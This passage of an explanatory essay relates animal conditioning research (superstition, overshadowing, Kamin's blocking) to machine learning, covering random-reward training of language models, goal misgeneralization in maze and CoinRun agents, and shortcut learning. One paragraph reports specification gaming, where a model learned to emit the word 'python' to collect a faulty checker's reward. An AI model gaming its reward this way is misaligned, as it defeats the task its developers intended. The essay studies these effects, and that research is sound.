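| Withheld food from birds that stayed near the hopper | Wall-directed behaviour does not develop | It developed in all four birds, and one kept it up |

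Of the birds that gave up the wall in the last experiment, one stood off to the side and two circled, as birds in the earlier experiments had done. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the hopper to the middle of the floor, two of four birds circled it with their heads down, the way pigeons search for scattered grain. The researchers concluded that food given at regular intervals brings out parts of the pigeon's feeding behaviour, and that the surroundings help determine which parts.

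Some evidence does support accidental reinforcement. In several older experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck a lit key for food kept pecking after the food became free. Timberlake and Lucas reply that pecking a bright target is close to natural feeding, so free food and a lit key could sustain it without accidental reinforcement. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that in many such experiments the pecking declined, often almost to zero. They also note that therapists routinely use free rewards to reduce unwanted behaviour, which would make little sense if accidental reinforcement were powerful. People don't seem especially prone to it either. In one experiment they review, only three of 20 students developed a consistent superstition when points came regardless of which levers they pulled.

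Skinner stood by his observation. On the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection* page, he recalls repeating it many times as a lecture demonstration and getting a "ritual of unpredictable topography". He was right that free food produces stereotyped behaviour, and Timberlake and Lucas also saw recognizable individual styles, with some birds scratching more and others swinging their necks more. Past rewards also had some effect, as the birds they had trained to turn moved around more than the others. Accidental reinforcement may well account for such details, but it poorly explains the main behaviour, which the birds shared and which persisted despite much stronger, deliberate rewards.

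### A model of accidental reinforcement

It helps to know what accidental reward would do if nothing else were at work. Suppose that a learner has two actions and receives the same reward whichever it takes. Let p be the probability of action 1, and let each reward move the learner a fraction a of the way towards always repeating what it just did:

after action 1: p → p + a(1 − p)

after action 2: p → p − ap

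Action 1 occurs with probability p and action 2 with probability 1 − p, so the expected change is

p × a(1 − p) − (1 − p) × ap = 0

If p = 0.7 and a = 0.1, the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.7, which raises p to 0.73, and action 2 with probability 0.3, which lowers p to 0.63. The average new value of p is 0.7 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.63 = 0.7, the same as before.

Individual runs do not stay at 0.7, however. The product p(1 − p) measures how undecided a learner is, and it is zero once the learner always does the same thing. Each reward multiplies the expected value of this product by 1 − a², which is 0.99 here, so the expected value halves about every 69 rewards and approaches zero. Every run therefore drifts to p = 1 or p = 0. Since the average across runs has to remain 0.7, 70% of the runs must end at action 1 and 30% at action 2. An observer of a single run would see the learner settle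 completely on one action, even though its choice had no effect on the reward.

With more than two actions, the probability that an action eventually displaces the others equals its starting share. If a pigeon begins with a dozen movements that are about equally likely, different birds will develop different rituals, as in Skinner's cages. If one movement starts with a share of 0.9, about nine birds in ten will end up sharing it. The model therefore produces both individual rituals and a bias towards what the learner already did, so behaviour that is common to a species does not refute it.

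The changes in behaviour show that something was pushing the birds in a particular direction, which does not happen in pure drift. If pecking the wall made up 2% of what each of Staddon and Simmelhag's birds did at first, the probability that all four would drift to it is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. Likewise, if pecking or turning had a share of 0.9 when Timberlake and Lucas made the food free, drift should have led all four birds to lose the trained habit in only one of 10,000 such experiments.

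In the model, the rate of drift is proportional to a², so dividing a by ten makes the drift a hundred times slower. Large batches also reduce the effect of coincidences, so an algorithm that combines large batches with small steps should be much less superstitious than one that changes noticeably after every reward.

### An agent that waits in a corner

Game-playing agents have developed behaviour that resembles a pigeon's ritual. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) trained agents on games with misleading rewards. In one game, Invest, the agent collects a few coins and can then give points to one of three bankers, who disappears and later returns with more. The green banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. The other two give larger returns but take 60 and 90 steps.

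All five trained agents invested only with the green banker, then ran to the far right of the board and waited in a corner until the banker returned. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting beside the banker would have earned more, because the agent could have reinvested sooner. When the researchers repeated the training, the agent behaved the same way but waited in a different place. They suggest that the agent had wandered off after an early investment, happened to be in that spot when the payout came, and had little reason to change afterwards.

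This is only partly like Skinner's experiment, because the payout did depend on investing and only the choice of waiting place was irrelevant. The run across the board may also have been useful. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that it took about as long as the green banker's delay, so the agent could use its position to judge when the reward was due. Similarly, pigeons often pace or turn in circles when they have to let time pass before a response will earn food. If the agent did use the run to keep time, chance determined only which of the equally useful corners it chose.

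To test the drift model, researchers could train a few hundred agents, record where each one tends to wander early in training, and check whether the final waiting places occur in the same proportions. They could also vary the banker's delay to see whether agents use the run to time it, since an agent that does should then look for a longer or shorter route. It is hard to rule out either idea with only five agents.

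### Language models rewarded by coin toss

Developers often train language models on mathematics by having a program check each final answer, with a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The program sometimes makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of such mistakes, and describe a simple measure of how much the reward still conveys:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of correct answers refused)

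A perfect checker has J = 1. A coin toss rewards half the correct answers and half the wrong ones, so J = 0, and theory predicts that the model will drift without improving. Experiments on code generation support this prediction.

*Spurious Rewards* (2025) describes an exception. Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Even for Qwen, the gains largely disappeared on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The result has wider importance because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

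Shao and colleagues proposed that the cause was clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or piece of a word). With the usual limit of 20%, a token's probability can rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but only from 0.01 to 0.012. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to write. Qwen-Math tends to reason in a style that resembles computer code, and if that style also works best for it, strengthening the style would raise accuracy.

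Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, tested this by repeating the training with and without clipping. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and by their calculation it contributed at least 17 times less to the update than the random rewards did. Clipping made the model's output less varied, but accuracy also rose without clipping, when the output became more varied, so less varied output can't fully explain the improvement.

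Their analysis also shows how GRPO differs from the pigeon model, in which reward only strengthens the action it follows. GRPO also makes unrewarded answers less likely. Chen and colleagues find that, with two actions and no clipping, the policy becomes more one-sided on average only while both probabilities are between 0.176 and 0.824. Outside that range, it tends to even out again. A learner at p = 0.7 would still drift towards a habit at first, but nothing would make the habit permanent.

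### Leaked problems or a stronger model

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. When Wu and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Random reward may therefore do little more than bring out memorized solutions. This fits the weak results on the 2025 AIME and explains why Llama did not benefit.

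Chen and colleagues argue that leaked problems do not explain the gains, because random reward also helped a version of Llama that had trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps without clipping, before the training became unstable. A smaller Qwen-Math model that may have seen the same problems did not gain as much. The Llama result is weaker evidence than it seems, because Chen and colleagues also describe both the original Llama and DeepSeek-R1 as contaminated on MATH-500, so the improved Llama may have known the problems too.

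Their own explanation is that strong models benefit because fewer of their answers are wrong, which leaves fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. They calculate how much of the credit that correct answers deserve is lost when the rewards are random. For a group of G answers, n of them correct, the ideal credit and the expected loss are

ideal credit = n(1 − n/G)

expected loss = n(G − n)/G

The formulas for the expected loss and the ideal credit are equal. Both give 3 when 12 of 16 answers are correct and 4 when 8 are correct. The stronger model therefore loses less, but random reward removes all of the ideal credit on average, whatever the model's ability. The variance of the loss is also smaller for stronger models, which explains why their training curves are smoother but not why their accuracy rises.

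Drift could also raise accuracy in a different way. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and each step succeeds only if the model uses a certain good habit, which it does with probability 0.9. The model then solves 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the problems. If random reward pushes that probability to 0 or 1, as in the pigeon model, 90% of runs end up solving everything and 10% solve nothing. Average accuracy rises from 35% to 90%, even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. A model that begins with good habits is also more likely to benefit, as Chen and colleagues observed. However, GRPO does not fix habits as firmly as this example assumes. The gain also appears only when the model samples its answers at random, because a model that always writes its most probable next token would already use the good habit every time.

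### Random reward as a probe

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, turned the puzzle into a method of measurement. They reasoned that if a model improves when the rewards contain no information about correctness, it must already have had the ability in some form. To prove the premise, they imagine replacing the checker with a different one. Training would proceed exactly as before, because it never uses the checker.

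They applied correct and random rewards to versions of OLMo-2, an open model, that its developers had saved and published throughout its training. They tested these on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorized, and found three stages. Early in pre-training, even correct rewards barely helped. At the end of pre-training, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points on average from 2.5%, while random rewards added only 4.3. A little later, after the model had begun training further on selected, higher-quality text, random rewards added 26.8 points on average from 13.5%.

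In another experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the checkpoint from the end of pre-training and this later one on identical stored answers with identical random rewards. Each checkpoint had 16 runs. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier checkpoint had written them, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The number of wrong answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both checkpoints, so Chen and colleagues' account can't explain the difference, which came from something in the later model.

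The prompt mattered as well. When the researchers replaced the arithmetic problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction too, no run ever scored above 23%.

These results vary widely around the averages. The gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs, which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Over the 12 checkpoints from this phase, the average effect of random reward ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. Some of the paper's most striking figures also come from the best of many runs. Picking the best run requires the correct answers, so it reintroduces some of the information that random reward was supposed to exclude.

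The drift model gives a rough idea of how much of this could be luck. If accuracy follows the probability of one useful habit, its average across runs should not change. At most 13.5/59, or 23%, of runs could then climb from 13.5% to 59% or higher. Four of the eight runs did, which is more than 23%, but if the true rate were 23%, at least four of eight runs would succeed about 9% of the time. The result was also the best of 12 checkpoints, so it is hard to reject drift from that result alone. The experiment with shared answers is better evidence that the model's earlier training matters, because it compares two learners under the same accidents.

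### Superstition, prior tendencies and goals

If random reward made language models superstitious in Skinner's sense, different runs would settle on different and mostly useless habits, and there would be no particular reason for accuracy to rise. If it brings out abilities the model already has, the effect should depend on the model's earlier training and on the prompt. The evidence favours the second explanation, although chance seems to strongly influence which runs show the effect. Random reward brings out skill in some cases and memory in others. Memorized solutions probably account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but they can't account for OLMo-2's gains on new arithmetic problems.

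In this respect the models resemble Timberlake and Lucas's pigeons more than Skinner's. Those birds' behaviour came mainly from what pigeons do around food, and the position of the hopper helped to determine its form, much as the maths instruction determined whether OLMo-2 improved. The mechanisms differ, because food itself evokes feeding movements in a pigeon, whereas a reward of 1 evokes nothing in a language model and only changes the probability of text the model has already produced. Someone who knew the pigeon literature could have predicted that prior tendencies would matter, but not that accuracy would go up.

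Neither outcome is goal misgeneralization, because a random reward teaches no goal, right or wrong, and nothing correlates with it reliably over a long run. A mistaken reward that the model can reliably trigger does give it something to pursue. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a faulty checker rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". Accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks fell from 85.6% to 0.6% as the model learned to produce the word. That is specification gaming, because the reward itself was wrong. The agents in Invest come closer to goal misgeneralization, since their reward was correct, but nobody tested whether they would still run to the corner once investing no longer earned reward.

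Chance could still play a part in goal misgeneralization when the reward is correct. In CoinRun's training levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level earned the same reward, just as the two actions do in the drift model. If chance determined which goal an agent learned, some agents should have learned to go for the coin and others for the end. Langosco and colleagues' agents generally ran to the end whatever the random seed, which suggests that something about the network, the algorithm or the level biased them toward the end from the start.

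## Overshadowing: which of two perfectly correlated cues is learned

The CoinRun agents' bias towards the end of the level has a parallel in animals. When two cues always appear together before food or a shock, an animal often learns much more about one of them. If it also learns less about the other cue than it would have if that cue had appeared alone, psychologists call the effect overshadowing. The Rescorla–Wagner rule explains overshadowing by the cues' salience and predicts how much the animal will learn about each. Neural networks also tend to learn one of two redundant features, but the imbalance is often more extreme than the rule allows.

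### Touch over temperature, sound over light

Pavlov (1927) reported in *Conditioned Reflexes* that when dogs were trained with cues from two senses at once, a touch on the skin usually obscured a change of temperature, and a sound usually obscured a light. The obscured cue had almost no effect by itself, however long the dogs had trained with both. To find the cause, he turned to experiments that combined two sounds. A whistle and a tone that seemed equally loud to people each produced 19 drops of saliva in a minute when the dog heard them separately. After training with the same whistle and a weaker tone, the whistle produced seven drops in half a minute and the tone only one. Pavlov concluded that the stronger cue overshadows the weaker. This was still an assumption for cues from different senses, and he wanted to test it by combining very weak sounds with very strong lights.

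One drop of saliva doesn't prove that the whistle did any harm, because a dog might learn little about a weak tone in any case. Later experimenters therefore added groups that trained with each cue alone. *The Scent of Mixtures*, a study of odour learning in ants, shows how this works. For each of 12 pairs of odours, some ants trained with the mixture, some with odour A alone and some with odour B alone. *The scent of mixtures* counts a result as overshadowing only if the ants from the mixture group respond less to B than to A, and also less to B than the ants that trained with B alone. Six of the 12 pairs met both criteria. (If the mixture had reduced learning about both odours equally, the pair would have failed the first one.)

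### The share each cue receives

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two cues that always appear together share the same prediction error on every trial. Dividing one cue's gain by the other's gives

ΔV_A / ΔV_B = α_A β(λ − ΣV) / α_B β(λ − ΣV) = α_A / α_B

The ratio is the same on every trial, so if both cues start from zero, their strengths always stand in the ratio of their saliences. Learning stops when the strengths add up to λ, which leaves each cue with

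Vᵢ = λ × αᵢ / Σα

If cue A has a salience of 0.4 and cue B has 0.1, A ends with 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 of the total and B with 0.2. If λ = 100, that is 80 and 20. Either cue would have reached 100 alone, so the rule predicts that pairing leaves even the more salient cue weaker. With β = 0.5, training proceeds as follows.

| Trials | A, trained with B | B, trained with A | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
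| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 35 | 8.8 | 36 | 9.8 |
| 3 | 46.3 | 11.6 | 48.8 | 14.3 |
| 20 | 79.7 | 19.9 | 98.8 | 64.2 |
| Limit | 80 | 20 | 100 | 100 |

After one trial there is no overshadowing, because nothing predicted the first reward and the prediction error was the same for every group. Overshadowing appears from the second trial and then grows. *Intraperitoneal sertraline and fluvoxamine increase contextual fear conditioning*, a study of two antidepressants in rats, fits this pattern. After two trials with a light and a noise together, rats feared the light as much as rats trained with the light alone. Overshadowing emerged after three trials in one experiment and four in another. The researchers added the extra trials only because two had not produced overshadowing, so this was not a planned test of the timing.

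These shares apply only when the cues always occur together. If the cues sometimes appear apart, the rule adjusts their strengths until the average error is as small as possible (again assuming the same β on all trials). The final strengths then depend on how well each cue predicts the outcome, and salience affects only how quickly the learner reaches them. Later experiments showed that neural networks depart from the rule on this point.

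### When overshadowing weakens or reverses

Several findings in animals do not fit the rule. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats appeared to show overshadowing after a single trial, possibly because an animal responds less to anything that differs from what it trained with, and a light alone differs from a light with a noise. The same problem arises when testing networks, since deleting an object from an image also makes the image unfamiliar.

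Sosa and Treviño also describe experiments in which animals were trained with both cues and then given the stronger one repeatedly without the outcome. Afterward, they responded more to the weaker, overshadowed cue. By the rule, cue B should have stayed at 20 because it was absent from those trials. The animals seem to have learned more about the weaker cue than they first showed.

The order of training also matters. In one experiment, Pavlov trained two cues separately before combining them. Neither overshadowed the other, and the existing connections stayed intact. Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, two fully trained cues should instead weaken each other when combined, with the more salient one falling from 100 to 20 and the other only to 80. But Pavlov's result comes from a single experiment, and the rule also predicts no change if each cue had only reached 50.

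A longer delay between an action and its outcome can turn overshadowing into its opposite, potentiation. In *Temporal contiguity determines overshadowing and potentiation of human Action-Outcome performance* (Alcalá, Kirkden and colleagues, 2022), 81 students pressed a key to shoot at invading mushrooms. An explosion followed after two or six seconds, and in some conditions the sky turned grey for half a second in between. The grey sky also predicted the explosion, so it should have reduced learning about the key. With the two-second delay, students did press less when the sky changed, 33.0 times on average compared with 36.7. With the six-second delay, they pressed more, 32.2 times compared with 29.5. The sky change also raised their ratings of how far their presses caused the explosions, from 44.9 to 56.6 out of 100, when the delay was six seconds, but hardly affected the ratings when it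 was two.

*Contiguity and overshadowing interactions in the rapid-streaming procedure* lists similar results from animals in fear conditioning, taste aversion and reward learning. A gap can also remove the effect, as Alcalá, Ogallar and colleagues (2023) found in *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity* when they put five seconds between a sound and an unpleasant outcome. The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't explain these results because it has no term for time within a trial.

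Salience also changes with experience. In *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, when people saw a colour and a symbol together for one second, the colour reduced learning about the symbol but not the reverse. Earlier training in which either category was relevant protected that category from overshadowing. Some human learning may not involve competition between cues at all. *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition* reports no such competition in a task where people learned to associate stimuli with health.

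### The colour that an agent sees

Langosco and colleagues also trained maze agents to reach a yellow line, then let them choose between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally chose the gem, as if colour had overshadowed shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek traced this choice to a cause more specific than colour. They first noticed that shrinking the image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 erased lines about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time.

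They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares in which both objects stayed visible and had pure colours. This cut a training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes and let them train more than 1,000 agents. In the main experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. They counted an agent as fully preferring an object if it reached that object first in 80% of levels, because agents heading for one object accidentally stepped on the other in about a fifth of levels.

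Most agents again chose the yellow gem over the red line. When a green line replaced the red one, many chose the line, although others still chose the gem. An agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red and green together. An agent that finds the yellow line through the green grid therefore can't tell it from a green line, while the yellow gem has the right colour in that grid but the wrong shape. So the split need not mean that some agents had learned about colour and others about shape, though it looks that way to a person.

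To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a black background, where the yellow line appeared only in the red and green grids. Given a red line and a green line, about as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. If an agent's colour channel explains its choices, agents that prefer green lines to red ones should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The preference for green accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the gem (R² = 0.56), which is a fairly strong relationship, but something else must also affect the choice. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned about shape as well as colour.

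The channel explanation also failed one test. A red line on a black background appears in only one grid, so the researchers expected agents that trained with it to generalize correctly. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly. In the red grid, the yellow line looks exactly like the line from training, so the agents that chose the gem must have responded to something else. The researchers have no explanation. They suggest that agents in a related test may have mistaken green and blue lines for walls, and the green in the yellow line might have led some agents to avoid it for the same reason.

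### Salience depends on the learner

Someone relying on human sight would have named the wrong cues in this maze. Animal researchers have the same difficulty. Pavlov found that dogs could distinguish shades of grey that looked identical to people, while most of them showed no sign of seeing colour. Quail that fall ill after drinking coloured, flavoured water learn to avoid the colour, while rats learn to avoid the flavour. *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* recounts these experiments and adds that the task can matter too. Pigeons trained with a light and a sound together responded mainly to the light when working for a reward, and mainly to the sound when avoiding something unpleasant.

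Salience therefore has to be measured in the learner itself. Sosa and Treviño discuss two methods for animals. One is to watch how strongly an untrained animal turns towards a cue. Rats, for instance, rear up at a light or touch the bulb. The other is to compare how much animals learn from their first pairing of each cue with the outcome, before experience has changed the cue's salience. The second method would also work for a network, as long as the network had the same architecture and input format as the agent being studied.

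Even then, one associative strength per cue may not be enough to explain the agents' preferences. If red and green are equally salient, the Rescorla–Wagner rule gives each half the total strength in every agent. That matches the agents with no strong preference but not those that favoured one colour. A small difference in starting strengths would hardly change this. If the total were 100 and red began at 0.2 and green at 0.1, the rule would take them to 50.05 and 49.95.

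A hidden layer changes this. In a simple network where each cue has its own path through the hidden layer, a cue's strength is the product of two weights, and each weight learns at a rate proportional to the other. The cue therefore gains strength in proportion to the strength it already has:

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβVᵢ(λ − ΣV)

With equal saliences and small steps, red and green now grow by the same factor, so a cue that starts twice as strong stays twice as strong. Starting values of 0.2 and 0.1 end at about 67 and 33. This could be how a random seed determines which cue an agent prefers, although real networks don't keep the paths of different cues separate.

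Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for rarer effects of the seed by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than an agent moving at random when each line appeared in only one grid. The seed also changed the training levels, so these differences may not have come from the starting weights. Someone training only ten agents would probably have missed both cases.

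### Easy features and starved gradients

A few years before this maze study, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examined which of two redundant features a network represents in supervised learning, where it learns to give the correct label for each example. In *What shapes feature representations?*, they made images in which they could control shape, texture and colour separately. They measured how "decodable" each feature was, meaning how accurately a simple linear classifier could read it from the network's internal activity. Before training, colour was the most decodable, followed by shape and then texture. Trained networks mainly represented colour when colour and shape predicted the label equally well, and mainly represented shape when shape and texture did. The less decodable feature sometimes became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, although it predicted the label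 perfectly.

This suppression goes beyond the Rescorla–Wagner rule, under which the weaker cue gains less but never loses strength. But decodability doesn't measure associative strength, because a network can represent a feature without using it. A second experiment tested use directly by giving a network strings of 32 ones and zeros that contained an easy feature and a hard one, which required combining several digits. The hard feature was right 90% of the time in every condition. The network relied on it when the easy feature was useless, but relied mainly on the easy feature when that was right 80% of the time. The condition with the useless easy feature works much like a single-cue control group, so this is a convincing case of overshadowing. But the Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts a different result in the long run, because the two features often disagreed and the better predictor should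 eventually have become stronger.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proposes a mechanism. Networks that sort examples into two classes usually train on the cross-entropy loss. Let m be the strength of the network's output in favour of the correct label. An example's influence on the next update is then proportional to the probability that the network still gives to the wrong label:

1 / (1 + eᵐ)

At the start m is near zero, and each example has an influence of 0.5. The fastest feature to learn raises m in every example that contains it. An example's influence falls to about 0.12 when m reaches 2, and to below 0.01 when m reaches 5. The network has to learn any slower feature in the same examples from the influence that remains. Soon it classifies its training examples correctly, and almost no influence is left for further learning.

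The paper defines starvation by comparing trained networks. Feature i starves feature j if increasing the strength of i, written sᵢ², lowers the trained network's response to j:

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

The paper proves, for a simplified network and two classes, that this happens when two features differ in strength and their learning is coupled. The Rescorla–Wagner rule meets the same condition if salience replaces strength. Increasing cue A's salience from 0.4 to 0.9 reduces cue B's share from 20 to 10. Both accounts therefore predict that a stronger competitor reduces learning about a redundant cue, so ordinary overshadowing experiments can't be used to distinguish them.

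If a network neglects the weaker feature because its error vanishes, preserving some of the error should restore learning about that feature. *Gradient Starvation* does this with spectral decoupling, which penalizes large outputs so that the network never becomes too certain. The researchers tested it on images of handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but usually contradicted it in the test. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with spectral decoupling, and 73.0% for a network trained without colour. The network trained with spectral decoupling still learned about colour, but it also learned about shape. These results support the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned their method on the test images. Colour was also the better predictor in training, so its dominance did not depend on salience alone.

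### Measuring salience before training

The claim that networks learn the easier feature is circular unless ease is measured separately from which feature wins. Hermann and Lampinen measured it as decodability in untrained networks, so their predicted order could have turned out to be wrong. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, instead trained networks of increasing size on one cue at a time and recorded how many parameters a network needed to memorize the labels. Networks needed about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale and 17,600 for shape, while even 273,000 were not enough for orientation. When all four cues predicted the label perfectly, networks of three different architectures relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the one architecture that used the other cues at all favoured them in the same order as the parameter counts. When the researchers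 removed colour, the networks relied mainly on scale.

The order hardly changed across ten random starts, unlike the choice between red and green in the maze. The model with a hidden layer suggests why. If two cues both start with a strength of 0.1 but have saliences of 0.4 and 0.1, the first grows about a thousandfold and the second less than sixfold. They end near 99.4 and 0.6, where the Rescorla–Wagner rule would give 80 and 20. Chance matters when saliences are nearly equal, but a clear difference in salience outweighs it. But Scimeca and colleagues' tests can't show whether the learned strengths were really so uneven, because they set the cues against each other, and a network with strengths of 80 and 20 would also follow colour nearly every time.

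Researchers can also change a feature's salience and test whether the network's reliance on it changes too. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated how well a feature predicts the label from how "available" it is to the network. They drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, then varied their sizes. An image network relied more on the larger object, even when the smaller one predicted the label better. In experiments without images, a linear network was nearly unbiased, as expected from the Rescorla–Wagner rule for features that sometimes disagree. Adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias towards the more available feature, and more layers increased it. The Rescorla–Wagner rule is linear, which probably explains why it underestimates the effect of salience in deep networks.

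*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures availability more generally, by how closely a feature's labels align with the network's tangent kernel. This kernel describes how a training step on one example changes the output for another. A network should learn a well-aligned feature quickly. Researchers can compute the kernel before training, so they could use it to estimate each cue's salience for each starting network.

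Saliences are numbers that must agree across pairs of cues, so they can predict how much of the strength each cue will take in a new pair, whereas a ranking by ease predicts only which cue will take more. Suppose that A takes 80% of the strength when trained with B, and B takes two thirds when trained with C. A is then four times as salient as B, and B is twice as salient as C, so A should take eight ninths, or 89%, when trained with C. Researchers who fit saliences to an agent's choices after training, as Brown and Young did with their maze agents, need to test them on new combinations of cues in this way. The red and green channels would make a good first case. Researchers could measure how decodable each channel is in 100 untrained networks, predict which colour each agent will come to favour, and then train all the agents on the same levels.

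## Blocking in rats: the effect, its explanations and the failed replications

In an overshadowing experiment, an animal meets two new cues together. In a blocking experiment, it has already learned that one of the two cues predicts food or a shock, and it may then learn almost nothing about the other. Kamin's discovery of blocking persuaded many psychologists that animals learn only when an outcome surprises them. An AI agent that first learns to pursue something correlated with reward might fail to learn the intended goal for the same reason. But blocking is less dependable than textbooks suggest, and one group of researchers failed to produce it in 15 experiments.

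### Kamin's experiments

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, measured a rat's fear of a cue by how much the cue interrupted its work. Hungry rats first learned to press a bar for food. Then, four times a day, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second shock, whatever the rats did. Rats that expect a shock press less, so Kamin calculated

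suppression ratio = presses during the cue / (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and 0 means the rat stopped pressing. A rat that pressed 40 times before the cue and 10 times during it has a ratio of 0.20. Four groups of rats ended with a test of the light alone.

| Trials with a shock, in order | Median ratio for the light |
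|---|---|
| 16 with the noise, then 8 with noise and light | 0.45 |
| 8 with noise and light | 0.05 |
| 8 with noise and light, then 16 with the noise | 0.25 |
| 24 with the noise | 0.44 |

The light came just before a shock eight times in each of the first three groups, but the rats that began with the noise feared it no more than rats that had never encountered it before the test. If contiguity alone were enough for learning, all three groups would have feared the light. The total number of shocks can't explain the result, because rats that received the same trials in the opposite order did learn to fear the light. Their fear was weaker than that of the 0.05 group, which Kamin attributed to the four days that passed before the test. Training with the light first also blocked learning about the noise.

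The Rescorla–Wagner rule reproduces this pattern. Call the pretrained cue A and the added cue X, and set λ at 1 and the learning rate αβ at 0.3. After eight trials with A alone,

V_A = 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.942

Only 0.058 remains for A and X to share. If they are equally salient, X ends with half of that, 0.029, however long the compound training lasts. Without the earlier training, X would have reached 0.5. If each cue had its own error, X would reach 0.942 after eight compound trials, whether or not the animal had already been trained on A.

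In a companion paper from the same year, *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin varied the amount of training. Rats given only four noise trials beforehand had a ratio of 0.26 for the light, between the 0.05 of rats given none and the 0.45 of rats given 16. The rule puts the light's final strength at 0.5 after no noise trials, 0.12 after four and less than 0.002 after 16, which matches the order of the results. Extending the compound training from 8 to 24 trials left the ratio at 0.45, also as the rule predicts.

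### Surprise restores learning

If the rats ignored the light because the noise already predicted the shock, a change in the shock should make them learn about the light. Kamin tested this by raising the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light first joined the noise. These rats came to fear the light, with a ratio of 0.14, an effect psychologists call unblocking. Rats that received the stronger shock throughout had a ratio of 0.36, so the change mattered more than the strength. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, the increase in shock raises λ, which creates a new prediction error.

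An extra shock five seconds after the usual one also allowed the rats to learn about the light. The extra shock did not speed up learning in untrained rats, so it probably didn't act simply as a stronger shock. Kamin suggested that the surprise might make the rat look back over what had just happened, or might make it more alert on later trials.

He first thought that the noise held the rats' attention so fully that they never noticed the light. He gave up this idea after looking at how 153 rats responded when the light first appeared. They had evidently noticed a difference, because their median ratio rose from 0.02 on the last noise trial to 0.15 on the first compound trial, before they could have learned anything new from the shock.

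The rats did learn a little from that first compound trial. Kamin gave blocked rats four further trials with the light alone, and they learned about it faster than rats that had never seen it. But rats that had experienced only one compound trial learned just as fast as those that had experienced eight, so the rats given eight had apparently learned nothing about the light from the last seven.

One experiment in Kamin's companion paper resembles moving the coin in CoinRun after the agent has learned to run to the end of the level. Rats first received 16 trials in which a noise ended in a shock. Over the next 16 trials, the noise ended in a shock when a light accompanied it, but not when it came alone. Only the light now distinguished the trials with a shock from those without, but the rats showed no sign of telling them apart and did not fear the light afterwards. Rats that received the same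 mixed trials without the earlier training learned the difference easily and had a ratio of 0.13 for the light.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts a delay here, but not a complete failure. With a learning rate of 0.3 on every trial and eight trials of each type, the light should reach a strength of 0.60 in the pretrained rats and 0.78 in the others. A slower learning rate on trials without a shock would bring the prediction closer to the rats' behavior. The result suggests that breaking a correlation may work much better early in AI training than late.

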